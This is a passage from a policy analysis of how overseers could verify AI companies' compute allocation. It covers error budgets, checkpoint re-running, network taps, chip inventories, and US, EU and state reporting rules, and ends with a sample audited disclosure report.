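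To match patterns, the auditor needs to know what each job should look like, either from running it on similar chips or from a model of the hardware. Pattern matching also has the weaknesses of the classifiers described earlier. It works well alongside the assumption that jobs run efficiently, because a software change that raised utilisation above the assumed level might also change the pattern.

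### An error budget

An error budget is the amount of unexplained compute an overseer is willing to tolerate. Suppose that a company runs one million H100-equivalents for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40% utilisation in 16-bit format. They perform

10^6 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6) = 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP

If the auditor cannot explain 5% of this, the residual is about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough for a training run above 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, and equals the output of 50,000 chips running all quarter.

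The auditor does not know how efficiently the unexplained chips ran, so the number of operations they could have performed is uncertain too:

| Utilisation of the unexplained chips | FLOP in a 5% residual | Largest residual that stays below 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.7 × 10^25 | 6.5% |
| 40% | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.3% |
| 60% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2.2% |
| 60%, in 8-bit format | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.1% |

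The assumed utilisation matters even more when the auditor uses it to convert declared work into chip-hours. Suppose the auditor has checked 2.92 × 10^27 FLOP of the company's work, which is 95% of the total at 40% utilisation.

| Utilisation assumed for the declared work | Chip-hours explained | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 109% | None |
| 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 45% | 84% | 16% |
| 50% | 76% | 24% |

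Raising the assumption from 40% to 45% triples the residual, although nothing about the company has changed. At 35%, the declared work would have needed more chip-hours than the company had, so either the assumption is too low or the company did some of the work on other chips. An auditor who can read each job's chip-hours from a reliable scheduler log should use those instead of the conversion.

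The error budget combines several smaller errors. Suppose the total is uncertain by 2% of capacity, the checked uses by 3% and the idle time by 1%. If the errors are independent, they combine to √(2² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 3.7%. If they all shift the result in the same direction, they add up to 6%. The lower figure is reasonable for an honest company with imperfect records. A company that wanted to hide work would benefit from errors in one direction, so an overseer worried about deception should plan for 6%.

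A residual within the budget is not evidence of a violation, but it could still contain one. The overseer should therefore set the budget percentage based on the smallest violation it needs to detect. That percentage has to fall as the fleet grows, because 5% of two million chips is twice as much compute as 5% of one million. Residuals also add up over time, so four quarters like the one above would leave 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP unexplained.

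If the residual exceeds the budget, Baker and colleagues would have the overseer first ask for an explanation, then investigate the sites or jobs concerned more closely. The overseer would demand that the company switch off clusters during the investigation only if the case were extreme.

In an allocation report, the residual could belong to any category. If a company reports that 45% of its compute went to R&D and 5% is unexplained, the true share could be as high as 50%. An overseer enforcing a cap could count the whole residual as R&D, which would give the company a reason to explain it. (VCAD has its own error target, which a later section covers.)

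No realistic compute budget is small enough to enforce a ban on particular research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. The 5% residual above would cover 150,000 projects of that size. Compute accounting could still help detect the later stages of such research, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and developers need far more compute to find out which.

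### Re-running samples

The auditor also has to verify that declared jobs took place, which it can do by repeating small parts of them. Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, throughout a training run. The auditor picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. For inference, it re-runs a random sample of requests.

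An auditor can catch widespread false claims with a small sample. If 5% of a run's segments were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of about 95%. If 1% were false, the auditor would need a sample of about 300 for the same probability. The required sample size hardly depends on the length of the run, so repeating 60 segments of a 10,000-segment run would add only 0.6% to the compute.

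An auditor also needs some assurance that the company did not construct the checkpoints after the fact. Baker and colleagues describe tests for this, such as checking that the training data came in a random order and that each checkpoint shows memorization of the data it was most recently trained on. Researchers have tried these tests only in limited experiments. The random-order test also does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data as it goes, and developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

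Repeating an honestly reported computation may also give slightly different results, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Baker and colleagues think that developers could make inference exactly repeatable by recording random seeds, keeping the same requests grouped together and using whole-number arithmetic. For training, the auditor would probably have to accept small differences and judge whether they are larger than chance would produce.

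To re-run a workload, an auditor needs the model, the code and the data, which are a company's most valuable secrets. The auditor would therefore have to work on a cluster that both sides have secured and that only the result can leave. For inference, the company must also keep customers' requests until the auditor has drawn its sample. By Baker and colleagues' rough calculation, storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing the requests, so privacy is the greater obstacle. They suggest keeping the data for only a few days or storing only a random sample.

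### Recording traffic

The jobs on the company's list can be tested by re-running them. A record of the cluster's network traffic can also reveal jobs that the list leaves out.

One proposal comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that invites experts to correct it. It works as follows:

1. A simple device called a network tap copies everything that passes between a group of AI servers and the outside.
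2. The tap calculates hashes of the data, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data, and sends only these to the overseer. The company keeps the data.
3. Later, the overseer picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The company enters that data into an isolated set of computers inside its own building, which check it against the hashes and repeat the work.
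5. The computers report whether the work matched the company's declaration and followed the rules.

The company cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones the overseer chose, because the hashes would no longer match. If it cannot produce the data, it fails the check. If repeating the work gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate.

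It is still uncertain whether the system would work in practice. Much of the traffic at a server is unrelated to running models, and Cankaya asks readers whether a company could realistically explain all of it. A computation that sends out almost no data would also leave little trace, so the overseer would still need compute accounting.

Taps on the links between individual chips would show more, but they could store only samples of the data. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, depending on where it sits. They write that proving from those samples that a cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem.

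### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof could let a company show that it ran a computation without revealing the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes a recent prototype that proves a specific model generated a specific reply. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token.

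Proving replies takes far more compute than generating them. Compared with ordinary serving software on eight H100s, the overhead was about 72 times per GPU, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. At 72 times, a company that used 1,000 chip-hours to generate replies would need roughly 72,000 more to prove them all. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the original 1,000 chip-hours.

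Proving a small random sample of replies takes only modest compute. One H100 can process about 110 tokens per second, so proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take about 47 minutes. Checking each proof takes about 17 more seconds. The company would first have to commit to a complete list of its replies, for example through hashes, so that it could not choose which ones to prove.

FlashProve proves too little for an allocation report, however efficient it becomes. A proof shows which model produced a reply, but not who asked for it, what it was for, how many chip-hours it took, or whether the chips did other work that day. The software is a prototype, and Anthropic does not promise that the published method, the formally checked version and the running code all match.

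### Undeclared sites

Even a residual of zero shows only that the company has explained its use of the chips the auditor knows about. If a company fully explains the use of one million chips at its known sites, the auditor still can't tell from this whether it has another 100,000 elsewhere. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator would choose whichever route is least likely to be detected, so precise accounting at known sites adds little if nobody is looking for other sites.

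A chip inventory addresses this gap by starting from the supply chain. The overseer records chips when they leave the factory and checks where they are until someone destroys them. Suppose suppliers' records show that the company in the error budget has received 1,060,000 H100-equivalents.

| Location | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Running at known sites | 1,000,000 |
| In storage | 20,000 |
| Scrapped | 10,000 |
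| Missing | 30,000 |
| Total delivered | 1,060,000 |

At 40% utilisation, the missing chips could perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, just below the 10^26 threshold. Adding the 5% residual at the known sites brings the total to about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. An overseer who judged each gap separately could miss a large run divided between them. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this, for example by setting the limit for each gap at half the overall limit.

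Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training will let many smaller sites work as one. Few companies make advanced chips, so overseers can monitor the supply more easily. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips at each site and installing cameras to check that none leave. Later, the time a chip takes to respond to servers around the world might show its approximate location, but this would require much better protection against tampering.

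Chips already sold are the main difficulty. An inventory that starts with new production would miss them, including those smuggled into China. Overseers would have to trace older chips through sales records and inspections, and rely on whistleblowers for some of the rest. A secret site needs builders, suppliers and maintenance staff as well as researchers, and any of them could report it.

In an audit of a single company, undeclared compute is more likely to be in a rented cluster or a subsidiary's account than in a hidden building. Checking the company's accounts and cloud providers, as described earlier, is therefore probably more useful than searching for secret sites.

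### When aggregate ratios are enough

Cankaya expects that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to guard against covert AI development or deployment. This is a judgement about what an agreement between rival states would need, not an experimental result. It refers to four example rules, which would require developers to keep their models' reasoning readable, report AI systems during and after training, deploy only approved systems (even internally), and prevent certain uses, such as fraud.

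The claim is clearly right for these rules. A company that devotes half its compute to inference would report the same ratio whether it ran an approved model or a forbidden one. The overseer has to know which model ran and sometimes what it produced, which is why Cankaya wants evidence that identifies each computation.

Other rules are about quantities, and for some of them a verified total is enough.

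| Rule | Would an aggregate figure be enough? |
|---|---|
| Own no more than a set number of chips | Yes, with a reliable inventory |
| Train no model above a set number of FLOP | Yes, if the overseer can also rule out undeclared runs |
| Use no more than a set share of compute for R&D | Only if the figure separates internal from external inference |
| Keep models' reasoning readable | No |
| Report every AI system during and after training | No |
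| Deploy only approved AI systems | No |
| Prevent certain uses | No |

Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction. An overseer can check a cap on the chips a company owns without knowing how the chips are used. To check a ban on certain kinds of AI development, the overseer can first verify how much compute went to development and then examine only that part in detail. An allocation figure would then reduce the private data the overseer has to inspect, though it could not show whether the company had complied.

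The level of distrust also affects how much evidence is needed. Cankaya assumes that a government and all its companies are working together to deceive a rival government. An auditor checking one company's disclosure under domestic law can usually interview staff, demand invoices and ask cloud providers to confirm their records. A small residual and a sample of traced jobs may be enough for that auditor, without a tap on every server.

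## What current reporting rules require

An auditor can make these checks only if a law or agreement gives them access to the figures. Current rules mostly require other information, such as the compute used for one model, the chips a supplier ships abroad or the energy a building uses. None of the rules below would reliably reveal the shift in the invented company's accounts, where R&D compute rose from 50 to 65 units between the first quarter and the second while the total stayed at 100.

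In the table, BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

| Rule | Who reports | Quantity | Threshold | How often | To whom | Divided by use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of September 2024, not in force | US companies | Large training runs and clusters | 10^26 operations, or 10^20 per second | Quarterly | BIS | No |
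| EU AI Act | Model developers | Training compute and energy for each model | 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties | Notice within two weeks, documents on request | European Commission | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | No compute figure | 10^26 operations | After incidents, plus regular risk summaries | State emergency office | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | No compute figure | 10^26 operations | After incidents | State office | No |
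| US remote-access rule, shipments | Chip suppliers | Chips sent to US-owned recipients in five countries | Any covered chip | Monthly | BIS | No |
| US remote-access rule, recommender exception | Chip suppliers | TPP provided to a restricted customer | 12 million TPP | When claiming the exception | BIS | One use only |
| EU energy reporting | Data-centre operators | Energy, water and related figures | 500 kilowatts of IT power | Yearly | EU database | No |
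| H.R. 9183 and S. 4727, bills | Data-centre operators | Environmental impacts | 50 megawatts | Yearly | US Environmental Protection Agency | No |

### The US proposal of September 2024

BIS proposed that US companies report every quarter if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or had a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024), the second test looked at the cluster's theoretical maximum speed, so utilisation did not matter. It applied only if the network between the machines ran faster than 300 gigabits per second. In 16-bit format, the limit on clusters works out at

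10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s

At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the two thresholds correspond to projects of roughly the same scale.

After each report, BIS would have sent the company further questions and given it 30 days to answer. They could cover the company's current work and its plans for the next six months, including the hardware, as well as who held the model's parameters and how the model had performed in safety tests. Companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm this every quarter, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. This is useful because an overseer otherwise cannot tell a company with nothing to report from one that forgot to file.

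BIS does not appear to have finalised the rule. AGORA still listed it as a proposal in November 2024. The executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect this information under the Defense Production Act, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) explains. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but that did not repeal the act, so a later administration could perhaps revive the proposal without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

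Even if the rule had taken effect, the invented company's reports would have covered only its clusters and large training runs, giving the false impression that it was slowing down. The reports would have included the extra internal inference and experiments only if BIS had asked about them.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires compute figures only for individual models. Under Annex XI, developers of general-purpose models must document the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

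The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

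The energy figure may add less than it seems to. If a developer does not know how much energy its model consumed, Annex XI allows an estimate from the compute. Take a run of exactly 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation:

10^25 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

At 1,450 watts per chip, that comes to about 10 gigawatt-hours. If utilisation was actually 20%, the run took 14 million chip-hours and 20 gigawatt-hours. An overseer would need a meter reading to check the compute against energy use, because an estimate would be based on the developer's own assumption about utilisation.

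Inference hardly features in these documents. The form that accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does include the amount of computation a model needs for a benchmark inference task, but this figure does not show how much inference the company ran in total or for whom.

Part of the invented company's shift could still show up in what it reports to the Commission. Internal inference rose by 20 units between the two quarters. The Commission's counting method would include those units in the next model's total if they generated private training data, but probably not if they ran coding agents for the research staff. Even if the units were included, the Commission would see only a larger total for that model, perhaps months later, and could not tell that the company had taken chips away from customers to build it.

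### State laws on the largest models

California's SB 53 applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer has to estimate its training compute to know whether the law applies, but the law does not require it to report the estimate. Developers must publish basic information about each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

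One duty in SB 53 comes close to covering allocation. The larger developers must send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The invented company tripled its internal inference, so a careful assessment might cover the change. But the law doesn't require the summary to include an amount of compute, so the company could comply without mentioning how many chips its agents used.

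New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers it covers, and requires safety frameworks and incident reports from them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it would not reveal the shift. Anyone who plans to rely on Illinois's SB 315 for compute data should check whether it requires developers to report a compute figure or only uses one as a threshold.

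I think it would be fairly easy to add a required figure to laws of this kind, because the developers they cover already have to work out the compute behind their largest models, and a state office already receives their reports. Agreeing on the categories would be harder.

### The US rule on remote access

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), comes closest to regulating how compute is divided, although it focuses on who the customer is. It responds to the practice, described earlier, of Chinese companies renting chips outside China. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the bureau collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

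A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP ratings of the chips concerned.

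National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the H100 at 15,832 TPP. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

or 758 H100s, since 757 fall just short. The same article gives ratings for other chips:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

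A B300 counts as 3.4 H100s by TPP, but only about 2.3 by 16-bit speed. The export rules use a chip's highest TPP score, which the B300 presumably gets in a shorter number format.

The limit is very low compared with the thresholds in AI safety laws. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. They draw about 1.1 megawatts, while in May 2025 BIS had told exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS never enforced the rule and has now rescinded it.

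#### What counts towards the limit

Several summaries of the rule describe the limit as applying to each customer separately, but this is not settled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the text is unclear on whether a data centre must add up the TPP available to separate restricted customers. Suppose a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each has access to 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they have 15.8 million. A cautious operator would use the combined total until BIS clarifies the point.

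The limit also applies across "linked data centers", sites whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. A digital link between them is enough. This definition resembles that of a cluster in the first section. An operator with 400 H100s for a restricted customer in one city and 400 in another would exceed the limit if the two sites are linked this way.

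TPP measures capacity, so the rule has no obvious way to account for time. Going by the definition, a customer with access to 758 H100s for a day has the same aggregate TPP as one that has them all year. Shared chips are even harder to account for. The rule also covers data centres whose customers train or provide AI models for restricted companies. If a model runs on 5,000 chips for thousands of customers and one of them is Chinese, someone has to decide how much TPP that customer has access to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advise companies to document their method. Those companies will have to divide a shared chip among its users, the same problem Aun and colleagues described for tokens.

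#### An amount and a share

BIS also says that an older control, from 2023, already applied to remote access. That control covers exports "for" a restricted company, and BIS now reads this to include cases where such a company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total compute, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explain. The new test is an amount and the old one is a share, so the two can give opposite answers:

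| Data centre | For a restricted company | Aggregate TPP | Above 12 million? | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 H100s | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes |

Using both a share and an amount as thresholds makes sense. A large data centre could provide a great deal of compute to a restricted company and still stay below a threshold based only on share. A threshold based only on amount would miss a small data centre that exists mainly to serve one such company.

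If a data centre in Norway with 5,000 H100s reassigns 800 of them from a Norwegian bank to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved and the total is the same. This applies to whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original export. The operator must therefore track how it divides its chips among customers for as long as it has them.

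Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies need a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. The rule does not define "significant volume", but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that BIS means the 12 million TPP figure.

#### Customer checks and reports

BIS expects a chip supplier to obtain the customer checks done by any data centre it sells to, including whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Data centres therefore have a strong reason to keep records of their customers, because without them they may be unable to buy chips.

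The rule's monthly reports have a narrower purpose than their name suggests. Suppliers now need a licence to ship covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but not if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Suppliers who use this exclusion must report each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the fields:

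- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and product code
- the TPP and the quantity
- the date

These would help an overseer build the kind of chip inventory described in the previous section, but they don't cover how the chips are used after they arrive.

Only one report under the rule links an amount of compute to a purpose. The licence requirement does not apply to compute that a restricted company uses exclusively for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. To use this exception, the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much aggregate TPP it receives and what checks the supplier made, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A system that generates text,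 images or other new content does not qualify. If a Chinese retailer rented chips for its recommender system and used a tenth of them to generate product descriptions, the exception would no longer apply.

That rule depends on the purpose of a workload, which will be hard to check from outside. The supplier has to rely mainly on contracts and on what the customer says. Katten also point out that the exception is inconsistent with the rule's introduction, which says that data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. They advise companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

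The invented company's shift would not appear in any of these filings. If it is an American company with chips in the United States, the rule does not apply, because nobody has exported the chips. If it is a Chinese company that rents its chips abroad, the rule applies, but the company has access to the same aggregate TPP in both quarters, whether it uses the chips for training, experiments or internal inference.

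The rule also may not survive in full. BIS used to say that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS clearly has the authority for every part of the rule. A court that agreed might keep the licences for shipping chips but strike down the controls on later changes in use, which matter most for allocation.

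### Energy reports

Energy rules cover far more buildings than compute rules do. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power report every year to an EU database. About 345 H100s, at 1,450 watts each, would reach that threshold. The reports cover energy use by the site and its IT equipment, water, waste heat and renewable energy, but do not separate AI from other computing.

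Many of the published indicators are ratios. The best known is power usage effectiveness, which *Regulation watch*, TechTarget's interview with Subodha Kumar of Temple University, defines as a facility's total power divided by the power its IT equipment uses. Kumar calls 1.1 to 1.2 excellent and anything above 1.7 poor. A site that draws 60 megawatts, including 50 for IT equipment, scores 1.2 whether its chips are used to serve customers or to train a model. The European Commission is also preparing a rating scheme and a minimum standard, which would make the ratio more important, but it still wouldn't show how the compute is used.

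The invented company's total energy use would rise slightly with the shift, because idle capacity fell from 10 units to 5. If an idle chip draws a fifth as much power as a busy one, and all busy chips draw the same, energy use rises from 90 + 2 = 92 to 95 + 1 = 96, or about 4%. A hot summer could have a similar effect by increasing the energy needed for cooling. An annual report would also combine the two quarters with the rest of the year, so a reader couldn't see the change.

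The United States has no equivalent national requirement, but two bills would create one. Representative Don Beyer introduced H.R. 9183 with Representative Nanette Barragán on 8 June 2026, and Senator Ed Markey introduced S. 4727 the next day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the House bill covers any facility or connected group of facilities above 50 megawatts that houses equipment for AI training, inference or deployment. Operators would report the "full range of environmental impacts" to the Environmental Protection Agency each year, and the public could read everything in the reports except confidential commercial information.

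Fifty megawatts, a hundred times the EU's threshold, would run about 34,000 H100s, before allowing for cooling. The bill would still cover every site large enough to matter for frontier training, and smaller sites that operate as a connected group. An operator that failed to report would first get a request to do so and, after six months, could face a penalty based on the size of the site and the length of the delay, though the bill doesn't set an amount. An earlier Senate bill, from 2024, would have made reporting voluntary.

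Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. But Democrats will then control the House, and Barragán sits on one of the committees that would consider a new version. The bill mentions training and inference only to define which buildings it covers. Because the reports would describe each site's combined impact, they would not show the shift, just as the EU's don't. An amendment asking operators to divide a site's energy between training and inference would at least give readers a rough split by operation, though not by beneficiary or purpose.

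### China and Malaysia

China requires companies to register some of their algorithms, but the register is about content and public influence. Under its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, providers that register must give their name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. The required items listed in the rules do not include a compute figure. Providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion use the same filing system.

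The government collects capacity data through the national monitoring platform, but it is unclear whether operators must join. Even if they must, a platform that tracked only capacity would show no change at the invented company, and one that also tracked how busy the chips were would show only a small rise.

Malaysia may soon require more disclosure than its neighbours do. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The outlet is minor, and the details are not yet clear. The import figures would help with the national totals discussed earlier, because Malaysia's recorded server exports to China differ greatly from China's recorded imports. To learn who uses the chips, the government would also have to ask the data centres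 for their customer records.

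## Writing a rule that makes allocation visible

A rule that revealed the invented company's shift would have to specify who reports, which chips count, what the report contains, how often it appears, who can read it, who checks it and what the penalty is for a false report. VCAD, the audited disclosure that Lifland, Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026, covers most of these points and is the fullest proposal so far. Dean and Larsen published their version quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any one detail. A drafter can borrow VCAD's structure and change the parts that look weak.

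### Who reports, and for which chips

California and New York identify developers by the size of their largest model. A threshold on capacity would work better for an allocation report, because a company can run a large number of research agents without training a larger model. A rule could cover every company that develops general-purpose models and has access to at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as the cluster threshold in the US proposal of September 2024. This would leave out universities, small developers and companies that only use other people's models.

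"Access" should include chips that the company owns, leases or rents, along with those of its parent, subsidiaries and affiliates. Google and Meta should report all their AI chips, with separate lines for cloud customers, advertising and other services. If the rule covered only their laboratories, each parent company could decide every quarter which chips to count as its laboratory's.

Work done on other companies' chips, or external compute, is harder to cover. The two weaknesses that worry Dean and Larsen most are external compute and the misclassification of capabilities work. External compute worries them partly because a company could exploit it without telling an outright lie. They want each report to state explicitly that the company is exploiting neither weakness. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals from the group behind VCAD, gives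 the example of an outside firm that generates training data and sends it back to the developer. It suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data at all. A rule that only requires disclosure can be milder. The company could list such purchases below its own total, with an estimate of the compute behind them, and do the same when a partner serves customers on its own chips.

### What companies log and publish

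VCAD starts with a database of every workload. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | Additional fields |
|---|---|
| R&D | Code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
| External inference | Model, tokens, whether the results feed into training, and the text unless the customer has a no-retention agreement |
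| Internal inference | The same, plus any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Model, tokens, text where available, and the workload it monitored |

Links between jobs are especially useful because they let an auditor see, for example, that a coding agent and the 400 experiments it launched served the same project.

The company then converts the hours to a common unit, estimates its idle compute, and uses both AI and staff to sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work. It publishes the resulting split, such as the 66% for capabilities work in the earlier example, along with its method, the chip-conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work.

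The company would draw this sample in proportion to compute, so larger projects are more likely to appear. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute in the sampled group, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If they used 1%, the chance would be 26%, but it would exceed 99.9% over a year of reports every two weeks. Someone still has to recognise the mislabelled project from its description, so the auditor should write the descriptions or check them against the code.

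In its full report of August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank where Fist and Khan work, asks companies to publish how they divide compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, other post-training, other R&D and commercial inference. This breakdown would show chips moving from customers to research, but it would not show a move from safety research to capabilities research because it is based mainly on technical operation. IFP also wants to know how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI systems compared with those designed by people. VCAD's public report has no such figure, but the links in its database could help a company estimate one.

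An overseer who only wants to delay large training runs would still need figures for experiments and internal inference, as well as for training, to see whether unused software improvements are building up. Lifland argues that delaying runs while software research continues would create a "software overhang" of these improvements, which could cause a sudden jump when training resumes.

### How often

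Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. Companies can reassign chips within days, so frequent reports give earlier warning. If a company moved half its chips on the first day of a quarter, a quarterly report would reveal the move after at least 90 days and a two-week report after 14, plus the time needed to prepare the figures.

Fortnightly publication would also let rivals see when a large training run had started, and auditors would have to sign off 26 reports a year. As a compromise, the company could send fortnightly figures to the auditor and publish a report each quarter, with a separate column for each month. There should be no gaps between reporting periods. The auditor should choose which days to examine only after those days have passed, because a company that knew the dates in advance could time its work around them.

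### A sample report

This sample contains two 30-day months of an invented company's quarterly report. The company has access to 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 360 million H100-equivalent hours a month. All amounts are in millions of H100-equivalent hours.

| Use | Month 1 | Share | Month 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 126 | 35.0% | 90 | 25.0% |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 6 | 1.7% | 9 | 2.5% |
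| Safeguard classifiers | 12 | 3.3% | 9 | 2.5% |
| Capabilities R&D: internal inference | 36 | 10.0% | 90 | 25.0% |
| Capabilities R&D: training and experiments | 108 | 30.0% | 90 | 25.0% |
| Research on both capabilities and safety | 12 | 3.3% | 12 | 3.3% |
| Safety research | 14 | 3.9% | 20 | 5.6% |
| Other internal work | 6 | 1.7% | 6 | 1.7% |
| Idle, verified | 32 | 8.9% | 22 | 6.1% |
| Residual | 8 | 2.2% | 12 | 3.3% |
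| Total | 360 | 100% | 360 | 100% |
| Capabilities total | 162 | 45.0% | 201 | 55.8% |
| Range for the capabilities total | 153–179 | 42.5–49.7% | 192–222 | 53.3–61.7% |

The capabilities total combines both lines of capabilities R&D, research that serves both purposes, and customer service that feeds into training. The range allows for 9 million hours of misclassified work in either direction. Its upper end also counts the whole residual as capabilities work.

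| Transfers from month 1 to month 2 | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers → internal inference for capabilities | 33 | Chips reassigned |
| Training and experiments → internal inference for capabilities | 12 | Chips reassigned |
| Idle → internal inference for capabilities | 6 | Chips reassigned |
| Safeguard classifiers → internal inference for capabilities | 3 | Chips reassigned |
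| Serving customers → serving customers, used for training | 3 | Work relabelled |
| Training and experiments → safety research | 6 | Work relabelled |
| Idle → residual | 4 | Auditor could not confirm |

| Source of compute | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | 216 | 216 |
| Rented | 126 | 126 |
| Affiliates' chips | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 360 | 360 |
| Outside the total: customers served on partners' chips | 30 | 45 |
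| Outside the total: AI-generated data bought from others, estimate | 2 | 2 |

Conversion rates are based on 16-bit peak speed. The company did not change the rates or its definitions between the two months.

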